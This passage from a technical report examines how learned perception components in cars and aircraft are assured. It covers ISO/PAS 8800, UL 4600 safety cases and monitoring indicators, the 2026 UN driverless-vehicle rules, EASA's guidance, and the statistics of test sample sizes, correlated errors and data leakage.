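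Generalisation is part of that argument. A developer who claims that a detector misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 on the road has to justify extending results from test images to future ones. ISO's August 2024 draft includes an example argument for models trained on labelled data, with "assurance claim points" where developers add support for an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. In the pedestrian example, they might need to support the assumption that the test images represent the conditions on the road. A test-set bound could support the inference from the measured error to the error in service.

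ISO/PAS 8800 has sections on quantitative targets, performance metrics and thresholds, but ISO's introduction and the published accounts of the specification mention no required generalisation bound, minimum sample size or confidence level. A project can set its own, and if its safety claim is a failure rate, its argument would be weak without them.

Werling and colleagues criticise how the two documents fit together. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already converted the vehicle's acceptable risk into an error rate for the AI component. ISO 21448 suggests this conversion for Level 3 and above but is vague about how to do it. Daedalean's study also lacked a link between error rate and risk, since it measured errors per image but derived no failure rate per flight hour. Werling and colleagues also note that ISO/PAS 8800 does not vary its methods with the required integrity level, whereas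 aviation standards add objectives as the assurance level rises.

### Data-set requirements

ISO/PAS 8800 treats a data set almost like a safety-related part, with its own life cycle. Abbaspour and colleagues describe six phases: requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Developers verify that the data meet their specification and validate that the data are suitable for their intended use. A data set can pass verification but fail validation if its specification left out something important, such as cyclists.

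Developers analyse the data for safety problems during the first three phases and turn each problem they find into a new requirement. They also derive requirements from nine properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Abbaspour and colleagues give examples of insufficient data, such as a set with few images of nearby obstacles, or a set with no night images for a car that will drive at night.

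They also warn against splitting neighbouring video frames between the training and test sets, or collecting all the data on the same streets. They cite research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public data sets used to train networks that map roads. Some places appeared in both the training and test data, and when the researchers separated the sets by location, performance fell significantly. Daedalean's runway extractor also made much larger errors on runways that were not in its training data.

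Some of the advice from Abbaspour and colleagues involves trade-offs. They describe splitting data so that the training and test sets contain similar proportions of each kind of object. This makes the two sets resemble each other, but both can still differ from real traffic. They also recommend including difficult cases in the test set, which helps reveal weaknesses but biases the average error.

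### Comparison with aviation

| | EASA's Issue 02 | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | ODD of the ML constituent, including distributions | ODD of the driving system | Input space of the AI system |
| Coverage | Complete and representative data | Known and unknown scenarios | Nine data properties, including completeness and representativeness |
| Numerical evidence | Generalisation bound, with values the applicant chooses | Validation target, which the developer chooses | Targets chosen for the project's assurance argument |

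The ODD in ISO 21448 corresponds to EASA's operational domain, while the input space in ISO/PAS 8800 is closer to EASA's ODD. Abbaspour and colleagues use "ODD" for the input space too, which could cause developers to miss conditions that matter only to the network. For example, "moderate rain" may be enough to describe the conditions a car can drive in, but developers checking images also need to know whether there are drops on the lens.

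Carmakers have an advantage over developers of a new aviation system in showing that their data are representative, because they can often learn from cars already on the road how common each condition is. But Werling and colleagues point out that those cars usually have older sensors, so data from them can be used to estimate how often a scenario occurs but not how well the new sensors will handle it. A company still needs a development fleet with the new sensors, and test-track trials for rare situations.

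The acceptable risk is also easier to measure on the road. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The usual aviation limit for a catastrophic failure is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, about 300 times lower. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the road figure covers deaths from all causes and the aviation limit covers a single type of failure. A large fleet of cars can eventually drive enough miles to test the road figure directly, which is why total mileage has become part of the debate about driverless cars.

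### Applications and revisions in 2025 and 2026

BMW's framework is the most detailed of these applications. Werling and colleagues use ISO/PAS 8800 to develop learned components, but add their own statistical validation because they consider the existing standards insufficient for Level 3 and above. After release, BMW monitors the cars for departures from the model's assumptions, and the framework allows the company to switch the system off on particular stretches of road.

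*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge. Such a model resembles Collins's cruise-level function more than a pedestrian detector because it calculates a physical quantity.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes the ISO/PAS 8800 life cycle as including continuous learning from real-world data. ISO's contents list places retraining alongside renewed validation, approval and deployment, which suggests that a new version goes through checks before customers receive it. Continuous learning does not have to mean that a car changes its own network while driving.

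ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving, was still in preparation when ISO published ISO/PAS 8800. One annex of ISO/TS 5083 applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving systems.

ISO lists both the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as "to be revised", a status ISO/PAS 8800 received on 10 February 2026. Two preliminary projects, numbered 8800-1 and 8800-2, suggest that ISO considered dividing ISO/PAS 8800 into parts, but both have the status "abandon". The revision could still go ahead in another form.

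## UL 4600 and the road-vehicle safety case

Under UL 4600, developers write a safety case, which consists of an assurance argument and its evidence. It covers the whole vehicle and everything its safety depends on, such as maps, maintenance and data services, whereas the assurance argument developers write under ISO/PAS 8800 covers the vehicle's AI components.

Underwriters Laboratories (2020), an American standards organisation, developed UL 4600 with the safety company Edge Case Research and published the first edition in April 2020. The third edition added self-driving lorries (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The standard is voluntary and covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it does not address whether a driver could take over in time.

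### What the developer has to argue

UL 4600 lets developers choose their own claims and evidence but requires them to address a long list of topics, called prompt elements. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, list five classes of prompt: mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended, and pitfalls. The standard has no pass/fail test criteria, as *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) points out. Such a criterion might require a car to stop for a dummy pedestrian in 20 trials out of 20.

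The scope of the third edition of UL 4600, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *UL Standard for Safety Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), includes the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, including training data, test data and field reports. If a test set contains few wheelchair users, for example, the developer has to explain why the measured error still supports the claim in the safety case. The scope also covers the effects of inaccurate simulation models.

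*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes the sections on sensing, perception and machine learning in the draft of UL 4600 that went to a vote. The draft requires a developer who claims that perception works acceptably to give at least the rates of false negatives (objects the system missed) and false positives (objects that were not there). Both rates are necessary because a detector that reports a pedestrian in every image would have no false negatives, even though many of its reports could be wrong.

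Developers can exclude difficult conditions from the ODD, but they must then show that the exclusion is safe. In one of the standard's examples, the ODD excludes snow. Snow can still fall without warning during a trip, so the developer argues that the car can stop in its lane and gives evidence that such stops will be rare enough for the added risk to be acceptable.

UL 4600 does not specify how much risk society should accept. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that a vehicle counts as safe under the standard if its remaining risk is acceptable as the safety case defines it, so the people who write the case decide what "safe" means. One highly recommended prompt limits their discretion by having them add up all the risks. A hundred hazards that each cause one death in 100 million hours look negligible separately, but together they cause one death every million hours,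 about three times the American rate for human drivers.

Developers may compare their cars with human drivers, but this takes a great deal of driving, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) acknowledges that the comparisons are hard to make statistically valid. Under UL 4600, test statistics are therefore one kind of evidence among several, and developers must keep checking them after release.

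### A claim about a pedestrian detector

Suppose a company's safety case claims that, within the ODD, the detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians. A miss means the detector has not found a visible pedestrian by the time the car is 30 metres away. At 50 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes hard needs about 21 metres to stop, so a detection at 30 metres is early enough. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

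The company tests the finished detector on 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, and it misses four. The measured rate is 0.04%, and an exact binomial calculation gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.092%, just below the claimed 0.1%. A fifth miss would have raised the limit to 0.105%, and the claim would have failed. (Hoeffding's inequality is of no use here. Its margin for 10,000 samples is more than one percentage point, over ten times the rate in question.)

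In guidance on verifying learned models, the University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* concentrates on whether the test data cover enough of the operating conditions and are separate from the data used for learning. An assessor should question both, along with several other assumptions:

| Assumption | Possible problem | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The test has the same mix of conditions as real driving | Only 500 encounters were at night, with three of the four misses, but 30% of real encounters are at night | The expected miss rate in service is about 0.19% |
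| The encounters are independent | Test cars drove in pairs, so the data contain 5,000 pedestrians twice, and the detector missed two of them both times | The upper limit rises to 0.13% |
| The labels are correct | Ten more pedestrians were so hard to see that both the detector and the people labelling the images missed them | The measured rate rises to 0.14% |
| The company tested the version it will release | Developers retrained the network after the test | The result applies to the old version |

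Any one of the first three problems would make the claim false or unsupported, and the assessor would not find it by checking the arithmetic, because the calculation is correct.

The definition of a miss also excludes pedestrians who were not visible at 30 metres, such as a child who steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead. The company needs a separate claim for such cases, for instance that the car slows down beside parked vehicles.

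The car could still be unsafe even if the claim were true, because a fleet that meets a million pedestrians a day could fail to detect almost 1,000 of them. The safety case must therefore cover what prevents a collision after a missed detection, such as a lidar that detects the same person, and why the lidar would not fail at the same moment.

### Safety performance indicators

A test supports a safety claim only if conditions on the road stay like those in the test. UL 4600 requires developers to monitor this with safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer has to treat the claim as false.

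For the pedestrian detector, the company could select 100,000 encounters at random each month and use lidar recordings and human reviewers to find the misses. If the true miss rate were one in 1,000, there would be 100 misses on average, and more than 120 in about 2% of months, so a threshold of 120 would cause few false alarms. If the miss rate rose to 0.15%, perhaps because winter clothing made people harder to see, the count would exceed the threshold about 99% of the time. One test car that met 1,000 pedestrians a month could not reveal this change, because it would miss 1.5 of them on average instead of one.

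The company thus tests its prediction about unseen data every month, on data from the roads where its cars drive. But the count includes only the misses the company can find. If the lidar and the reviewers also overlook a pedestrian, and there is no collision, nobody records a miss. Ratiu and colleagues, some of whom work for Volkswagen companies, point out more generally that a crossed threshold contradicts the claim, but that a claim can also be false while its SPI stays within its threshold.

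Collisions with pedestrians are a lagging indicator, because they reveal a problem only after someone may have been hurt. Late detections and unexpected emergency braking are leading indicators, which can give a warning beforehand. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. It also highly recommends comparing predictions based on the leading indicators with what happened, and recalibrating the indicators.

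Only data can show whether a leading indicator predicts crashes. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of two candidates on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes by human drivers, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, an online database of vehicle regulations. One candidate, the distance to the vehicle ahead, rated a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a random piece of normal driving about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing). Because crashes are rare, an alarm based on this indicator could still go off far more often in normal driving than before a crash.

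The company also has to respond in time. Depending on the risk, it can lower the cars' speed, keep them out of certain areas, retrain the network or take the fleet off the road. Ratiu and colleagues warn that the response may come too late, and that no set of SPIs is certain to cover a large safety case in a changing environment. They propose monitoring the SPIs themselves. If a car hits a pedestrian and no lower-level SPI had crossed its threshold beforehand, those SPIs were inadequate and the company needs new ones.

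UL 4600 has developers record which version of the system each safety performance indicator (SPI) measurement came from, and reconsider the SPIs when they assess an update. Without this record, a company could combine 90,000 encounters from an old network with 10,000 from a worse new one and see little change in the overall result.

### Conformity and published safety cases

A company establishes conformity to UL 4600 through a self-audit and an independent assessment, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The independent assessor may work for the same company. A declaration of conformity therefore means little to outsiders unless they know who assessed the case and what evidence the assessor saw.

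Uber's self-driving division, Uber ATG, published a safety case framework in July 2019, before the first edition of UL 4600 came out, and allowed others to reuse it. A framework shows which claims a company intends to make, but outsiders also need the test results to judge whether the claims are true. For the pedestrian detector, they would need to know at least how many encounters there were, how the company chose them, and how many the detector missed. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) combined UL 4600 with the ISO specification for automated driving.

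### The UN regulations

Safety cases are now moving from a voluntary standard into law. On 24 June 2026, a vehicle standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. There are two texts with largely the same technical content, and AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains how they differ in law:

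- Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries to incorporate into their own rules. They can use it with government approval or let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.
- UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle. Countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals.

Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of it on 30 July, and it takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

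Manufacturers will need a safety case, in-service monitoring, and a safety management system, which is the company's organisation and procedures for managing risk. *UN adopts world's first global safety rules for fully autonomous vehicles* (Alvarez, 2026) adds that independent auditors must check the management system and that manufacturers must show that their simulations are credible. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative said when the forum considered the drafts in March that they relied more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests.

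The rules do require some numbers. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph requiring manufacturers to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Assessors then judge whether simulation, track tests and road tests together cover enough. Because road tests are one of these three sources, Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far in concluding that miles driven do not count as evidence.

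Coverage in this sense is close to what EASA calls completeness, so even full coverage does not show how often the detector misses a pedestrian in service. The published accounts of the regulation give no required failure rate, sample size or confidence level. The manufacturer sets the targets, and an authority judges the result.

Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. In October, Japan proposed a review of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does the whole driving task, from camera image to steering. A car with such a system may have no separate pedestrian detector whose misses the developer could count, so the developer would have to make the claim about the car's behaviour, such as how often it fails to brake for a pedestrian.

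### US federal and state rules

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects afterwards. No federal rule yet requires a safety case or statistical evidence before a driverless car goes on sale. A standing order requires companies to report certain crashes. In comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026) asked that companies also report miles driven, because crash counts alone do not give a crash rate.

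The United States is a party to the agreement behind Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party is expected to start incorporating all or part of an adopted regulation, or to notify the forum in writing if it cannot. So the June vote did not by itself require American companies to produce a safety case.

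The federal government is instead planning standards for driving competency, which the US Department of Transportation promised in September 2026 in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. NHTSA expects to use objective, repeatable tests of particular driving skills. Such tests are easier to enforce than a safety case, but provide little evidence about rare failures. If a car stops for a dummy pedestrian in all of 30 independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is still almost 10%, and that limit applies only to the tested situation.

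Safety cases may enter American practice through voluntary guidance. In July 2026, NHTSA opened a consultation on new guidance for automated driving, which may include a chapter on safety cases. Comments are due by July 2027. State and local authorities also regulate where and how driverless cars operate.

### Persuasive cases and independent assessment

The main criticism of safety cases is that a company can write a convincing one for an unsafe car. The company chooses the claims, the tests and the definition of acceptable risk, and it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. In the pedestrian example, a case with 10,000 encounters and a confidence limit of 0.092% looks rigorous even if nearly all the encounters were in daylight. Consumer Reports warned NHTSA that without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations".

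Defenders of safety cases answer that someone other than the author has to assess them. UL 4600 includes such an assessment, but an assessor employed by the company may find it hard to reject a case shortly before a launch. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to evaluate the claims itself or require outside experts to do so. The UN rules come closer to this because they include independent audits, have an authority evaluate the safety case, and allow confirmatory tests.

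Confirmatory tests can expose a serious weakness, but they are usually too small to check a low failure rate. A regulator that staged 300 independent encounters without a miss could conclude with 95% confidence only that the detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians, which is ten times the rate the company claims. To check the company's claim, the assessor needs the company's own records, including how it selected the encounters, who labelled them, and whether the detector had failed earlier versions of the test. After release, the assessor also needs the SPI data and the number of encounters they are based on, since a company that sets its own thresholds can set them too high to be crossed.

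## From failure rates per flight hour to numbers of test samples

The regulator's 300 encounters without a miss and RAND's 275 million miles without a death come from the same rule. Aviation engineers can use it to convert a permitted failure rate into a number of test hours. Converting hours into a number of test images requires further assumptions, which can matter more than the amount of data.

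### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. A tester who wants confidence 1 − δ that the failure probability is below p needs a test so long that a system with failure probability p would pass it with probability δ at most. Setting e^(−pn) equal to δ gives

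n = ln(1/δ) / p

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln 20 is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs about 3/p trials. At 99% the figure is 4.6/p, and at 99.9% it is 6.9/p. If failures occur at a constant rate, the same formula works with hours in place of trials:

| Permitted rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | One aircraft flying day and night | 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each |
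|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (minor) | 3,000 | 4 months | 9 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 34 years | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 1,000 years |

The last column is of little help before approval, because the fleet does not exist yet. A manufacturer with ten test aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would need 30 years to fly enough hours for the "major" row.

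A single failure ends such a test, so a tester may prefer to allow one. The chance of at most one failure is e^(−pn)(1 + pn), which falls to 5% when pn is 4.74. For a limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, the test then takes 474,000 hours instead of 300,000. In return, a system whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit has a 92% chance of passing instead of 74%.

The tester has to choose between the two tests in advance. Someone who plans the shorter test, sees one failure and then extends it to 474,000 hours has given the system two chances to pass. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

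### From flight hours to camera frames

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 frames in an hour. If one wrong frame were enough to cause a major failure, the network could be wrong on only one frame in about 11 billion. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, gave the general conversion. If a system receives K inputs an hour and may fail with probability P over t hours, the permitted failure probability per input is

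p = −ln(1 − P) / Kt

For a probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, with ten inputs a second, p is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Image networks make errors far more often than such failure rates allow. At 30 frames per second, a network that is wrong on 1% of frames makes 1,080 errors an hour, but it can still be part of a safe system if the software that uses its output ignores brief errors. A per-frame error rate therefore doesn't measure safety until engineers specify which pattern of errors makes the system fail.

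Suppose the system fails only after five wrong frames in a row, which takes a sixth of a second. The network is wrong on 1% of frames in every row of this table:

| Relation between errors | Chance that all five frames are wrong | System failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00001 |
| After a wrong frame, the next is wrong 10% of the time | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 |
| After a wrong frame, the next is wrong 50% of the time | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 34 |
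| The five frames are always right or wrong together | 10⁻² | 216 |

The system roughly meets the limit for major failures if errors are independent, but fails every 17 seconds if they are fully correlated. Even a weak correlation between neighbouring frames (second row) raises the failure rate by a factor of about 10,000. Independence is also the least realistic case, since errors stayed correlated for about three seconds on Daedalean's landing approaches.

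### EASA's nine steps

EASA links model error to system failure in two anticipated means of compliance. Under MOC SA-01-7, if the safety assessment needs numbers, the applicant's performance metrics should give a conservative estimate of the probability of each of the component's failure modes, such as giving no guidance or wrong guidance. Under MOC SA-01-8, the applicant uses the generalisation gap from LM-04 to set margins on the performance requirements.

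Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, had similarly proposed adding a generalisation bound to the measured error and using the result to derive the probability of a hazard. They acknowledged that even a promising recent bound was orders of magnitude away from the measured errors.

EASA offers a nine-step example of how to do this. The figures below, for a runway detector, are illustrations:

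1. Describe the model's inputs and outputs, and the conventional processing before and after it.
2. List the failure modes. The one that matters here is wrong guidance without a warning.
3. Choose a metric and a provisional threshold. A frame counts as wrong if the runway's position is off by more than ten metres.
4. Translate the metric into a probability for the failure mode. The detector is wrong on 0.57% of 100,000 independent test frames.
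5. Calculate a generalisation bound, from the model's complexity or from held-out data, and use it as a margin. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.43 percentage points at 95% confidence.
6. Repeat the translation with the margin included. The error rate in operation is at most 1%.
7. Analyse how the later processing changes this probability. The tracker passes on an error only after five wrong frames in a row.
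8. Study the cases with the largest errors and find mitigations, such as removing part of the ODD.
9. Derive the safety requirements.

If the margin at step 5 is too large, EASA suggests constraining the learning process further or changing the design of the system.

Learning theory is used at step 5, but the result depends far more on step 7. Removing the margin entirely would reduce the error rate from 1% to 0.57%, which would cut the system's failure rate by a factor of about 17 if errors were independent. Whether errors are independent or fully correlated changes the failure rate by a factor of 20 million. For step 7, EASA asks for an analysis of the later processing but doesn't mention correlation between successive inputs. It acknowledges in a footnote that relating machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is challenging and needs more research.

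### What an average can hide

EASA also warns that the errors in this calculation are "quantities on average". Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis written with Leonardo's helicopter division, includes a made-up example that shows how much this can matter. It gives the rate of unacceptable errors for a model that processes images:

| Light and visibility | Samples | Error rate |
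|---|---|---|
| Day, over 5 km | 3,333 | 0.3% |
| Night, over 5 km | 2,500 | 0.8% |
| Dusk, 1–5 km | 1,000 | 1.4% |
| Night, 1–5 km | 200 | 2.5% |
| Dusk, under 1 km | 155 | 3.1% |
| Night, under 1 km | 96 | 4.8% |

The overall error rate is 0.8%, but a crew landing at night in less than a kilometre of visibility faces six times that rate for the whole approach. The average understates the risk even more if the system fails only after several errors in a row. Even if errors are independent within each condition, the true chance of five in a row is about 130 times the chance calculated from the 0.8% average. More than three quarters of that true chance comes from the last row, which holds 1.3% of the samples. An applicant who averages the error rate at step 6 and then uses that average to analyse the tracker at step 7 will therefore underestimate the risk, however good the bound is.

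Dalla Corte sets two limits on the error rate. If the worst failure would be major, the overall rate must be below 5% minus the generalisation margin, and the rate in each of the most difficult conditions must be at most 7.5%. A model that exceeds the second limit needs more development or a narrower ODD.

The last row passes, at 4.8%. But five errors in 96 samples give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 10.6%, so the data do not show that the model meets the 7.5% limit. Dalla Corte adds no margin to the local limit, partly because collecting extra samples of rare conditions would make the data set less representative. A separate test set for each difficult condition would avoid this problem. About 300 samples with the same error rate would be enough to show that the model meets the limit.

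### From an error rate to failures per hour

Neither limit corresponds to a failure rate per hour. The thesis applies them to a hypothetical system that predicts a helicopter's movement over the next 10 seconds from the last 12 seconds of flight data, sampled five times a second. If the model makes a new prediction with every sample, an error rate of 5% means 900 unacceptable predictions an hour. Dalla Corte relies on monitors and other safeguards to bring the system's failure rate down to the required level.

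The thesis sketches a conversion to failures per flight hour as a direction for future work. It covers systems that fail after one error, after k errors in a row, or after m errors within a time window. For k errors in a row, Dalla Corte multiplies pᵏ by N/k, where N is the number of outputs in an hour. This counts separate groups of k outputs and misses runs that begin in one group and end in the next. In the camera example, this formula gives about 2 × 10⁻⁶ failures an hour, a fifth of the correct figure for independent errors.

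The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. Each prediction uses 60 samples, and the next uses 59 of the same 60, so a model that is wrong now will probably still be wrong a fifth of a second later. Dalla Corte calls the assumptions strong and leaves the conversion out of the main framework. The thesis shows that an applicant can turn EASA's two means of compliance into definite pass marks, but these are based on engineering judgement about what a good model can achieve, not on a permitted failure rate.

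### The case against testing for 10⁻⁹

Researchers asked whether testing could show that software meets the limit for catastrophic failures long before anyone proposed neural networks for airliners. Butler and Finelli calculated that software with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

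They also examined reliability growth models, which use past failures to predict how reliable a program becomes as developers remove its bugs. They fitted such a model to data from six programs and extrapolated to the required reliability. By this extrapolation, finding just the last bug that developers would have to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Testing faster than real time helps only if the system is slow, meaning that it receives inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure is 1.3 years. At ten inputs a second, it is more than a million years. A runway detector is a fast system, while Collins's cruise-level function, whose advice changes slowly, may be closer to a slow one.

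Some software has so few possible inputs that engineers can test them all and need no statistics. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) reports a simple test setup that ran 320 cases a second on one processor core, enough to test a million inputs in under an hour. Like the method used for the collision-avoidance tables, testing every input does not work for images.

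Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which a tester starts from a prior belief and updates it with the results. A tester who starts with no knowledge and sees t hours without a failure should expect an even chance of another t hours without one. Showing that the median time to the next failure is a billion hours therefore takes a billion hours of testing without a failure. By their formula, one failure during the test multiplies the required time by 2.4.

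A developer's good record is only limited evidence that its next system will work. If a development method has worked n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it works next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company whose first ten detectors all met their targets, that is 92%. The remaining 8% chance that the eleventh misses its target is far too high to support a claim of 10⁻⁹.

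Readers often took the 1993 paper to mean that nobody can support a claim better than 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected this reading and said the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests feasible, which shifted the doubt to questions such as whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the test results is correct.

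### Redundancy and monitors

Redundancy also depends on independent errors, as in BMW's three-sensor example. Butler and Finelli considered three separately written programs that vote once a second, each with a 10⁻⁶ probability of being wrong on any vote. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong on the same vote within an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without independence, it could be as high as about 10⁻².

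Experiments have shown that separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions written to the same specification and ran each on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for all programmers to handle correctly, so one version's failure makes another's more likely. The dark, misty approaches in Dalla Corte's table have the same effect.

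EASA's MOC SA-01-9 lists checking that redundant items have uncorrelated errors as an example of good practice. This is partly feasible for image networks because they make mistakes so often. Two networks that are each wrong on 1% of frames would share about ten errors in 100,000 frames if their errors were independent. If a tester finds 300, the second network adds much less protection than it seems to. But this check works only for frequent errors. Suppose each channel fails once in 100,000 hours and both fail together once in ten million hours. Joint failures are then a thousand times more frequent than they would be under independence, but a century of testing will probably show none.

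Another option is to add a conventional monitor that compares the network's output with some other measurement, such as height from a radio altimeter. If the permitted failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour and the learned part of the system fails once in 1,000 hours, the monitor may miss at most one failure in 10,000. The zero-failure rule then requires testing the monitor on 30,000 real failures. Collecting these at one per 1,000 hours takes 30 million hours, the same as testing the whole system.

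The monitor therefore saves test time only if engineers can produce realistic failures artificially or show by proof and review that the monitor works. The *design for validation* approach turns this into a rule that a system's reliability should not depend directly on quantities engineers cannot determine accurately.

In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that careful development is evidence that a program has no faults, not that it has a particular failure rate. This argument suits a simple monitor, but not a network that is known to be wrong on 1% of frames. If engineers are 99% sure that the monitor is perfect, and assume that an imperfect one would miss every network failure, the expected failure rate of the whole system is 1% of the network's rate. The monitor must also be able to detect the type of error the network makes. For example, an altimeter can reveal a wrong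 height, but not guidance to the wrong parallel runway.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Prior evidence can also shorten the test. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that a strong prior belief needs a scientific basis, and few engineers can justify a complete probability distribution for an unknown failure rate. Researchers later developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only what the evidence supports and the calculation uses the least favourable distribution consistent with those statements.

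For example, an assessor might be 90% sure, before any testing, that a system fails less than once in a million hours. The claim to be shown is weaker, at 10⁻⁵ per hour. In the worst case, there is a 90% chance that the true rate is exactly 10⁻⁶ and a 10% chance that it is just above 10⁻⁵. After t failure-free hours, the odds in favour of the claim are

9 × e^(0.000009 t)

to one. They reach 19 to one, or 95% confidence, after about 83,000 hours instead of 300,000. The saving is useful, but it is a factor of less than four. The same calculation for 10⁻⁹, starting from 90% confidence in 10⁻¹⁰, still requires 830 million hours. For a learned component, the assessor also has to find grounds for the initial 90%, and a bound on the average error per frame does not provide them.

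### Lowering the requirement

Butler and Finelli thought one could either accept a level of reliability that tests can show or give up measuring reliability. British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s took the first option and did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower failure rate had to add separate protection.

EASA's limit on criticality, which Halldale reports is also part of the agency's 2025 proposal, has a similar effect. At level C, the usual target is the one for major failures, 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Even if the assessor starts with 90% confidence, ten test aircraft each flying 1,000 hours a year would need more than eight years to show by flying alone that the target is met.

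## Independent test data and random sampling of operations

The sample sizes worked out above assume independent trials drawn from real operation. "Independent" can stand for several different demands on test data, and a data set may meet one and fail another:

| Demand | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| The test data played no part in development | A developer trains on an image and then tests on it |
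| The test samples are independent of one another | The test set consists of neighbouring frames from one film |
| The test samples follow the distribution met in service | All test flights take place in sunshine, but the aircraft also flies in rain |

A test-set bound is valid only if the data meet all of these demands, which EASA spreads over several passages of Issue 02. Its glossary defines independent data sets as having no data in common and being statistically independent to some degree, which EASA equates with i.i.d. This definition conflates two properties, because whether samples are i.i.d. depends on how each was drawn, not on whether two data sets overlap. EASA also doesn't explain what level of independence is enough. Its means of compliance are clearer. DM-07-5 covers the separation of the test set from the other data, and under DM-07-2, on representativeness, the applicant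 verifies that the samples were drawn independently from the right distribution.

### "No common data point"

For safety-related applications, DM-07-5 calls for a test set that has "no common data point" with the training and validation sets. For a camera system, a data point is presumably one frame. Suppose a company films runway approaches at six frames a second and puts a random 20% of the frames in the test set. No frame is in two sets, so the company has followed the rule. But about 96% of the test frames have a near copy, taken a sixth of a second earlier or later, in the training or validation set, because only 4% have both neighbours in the test set. Engineers call this data leakage. A network that has memorised its training frames will do well on such a test whether or not it can recognise an unfamiliar runway.

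EASA expects applicants to apply the glossary definition strictly for higher-criticality systems. For low-criticality systems, it could accept some overlap between the test set and the other sets, but it does not say how much. Exact copies have a limited effect. If 10% of the test images were also training images, and the network gets all of those right, an error rate of 5% on new images would be measured as 4.5%. The applicant can also find the copies and delete them. Near copies are worse because they can affect almost the whole test set, and comparing files will not reveal them.

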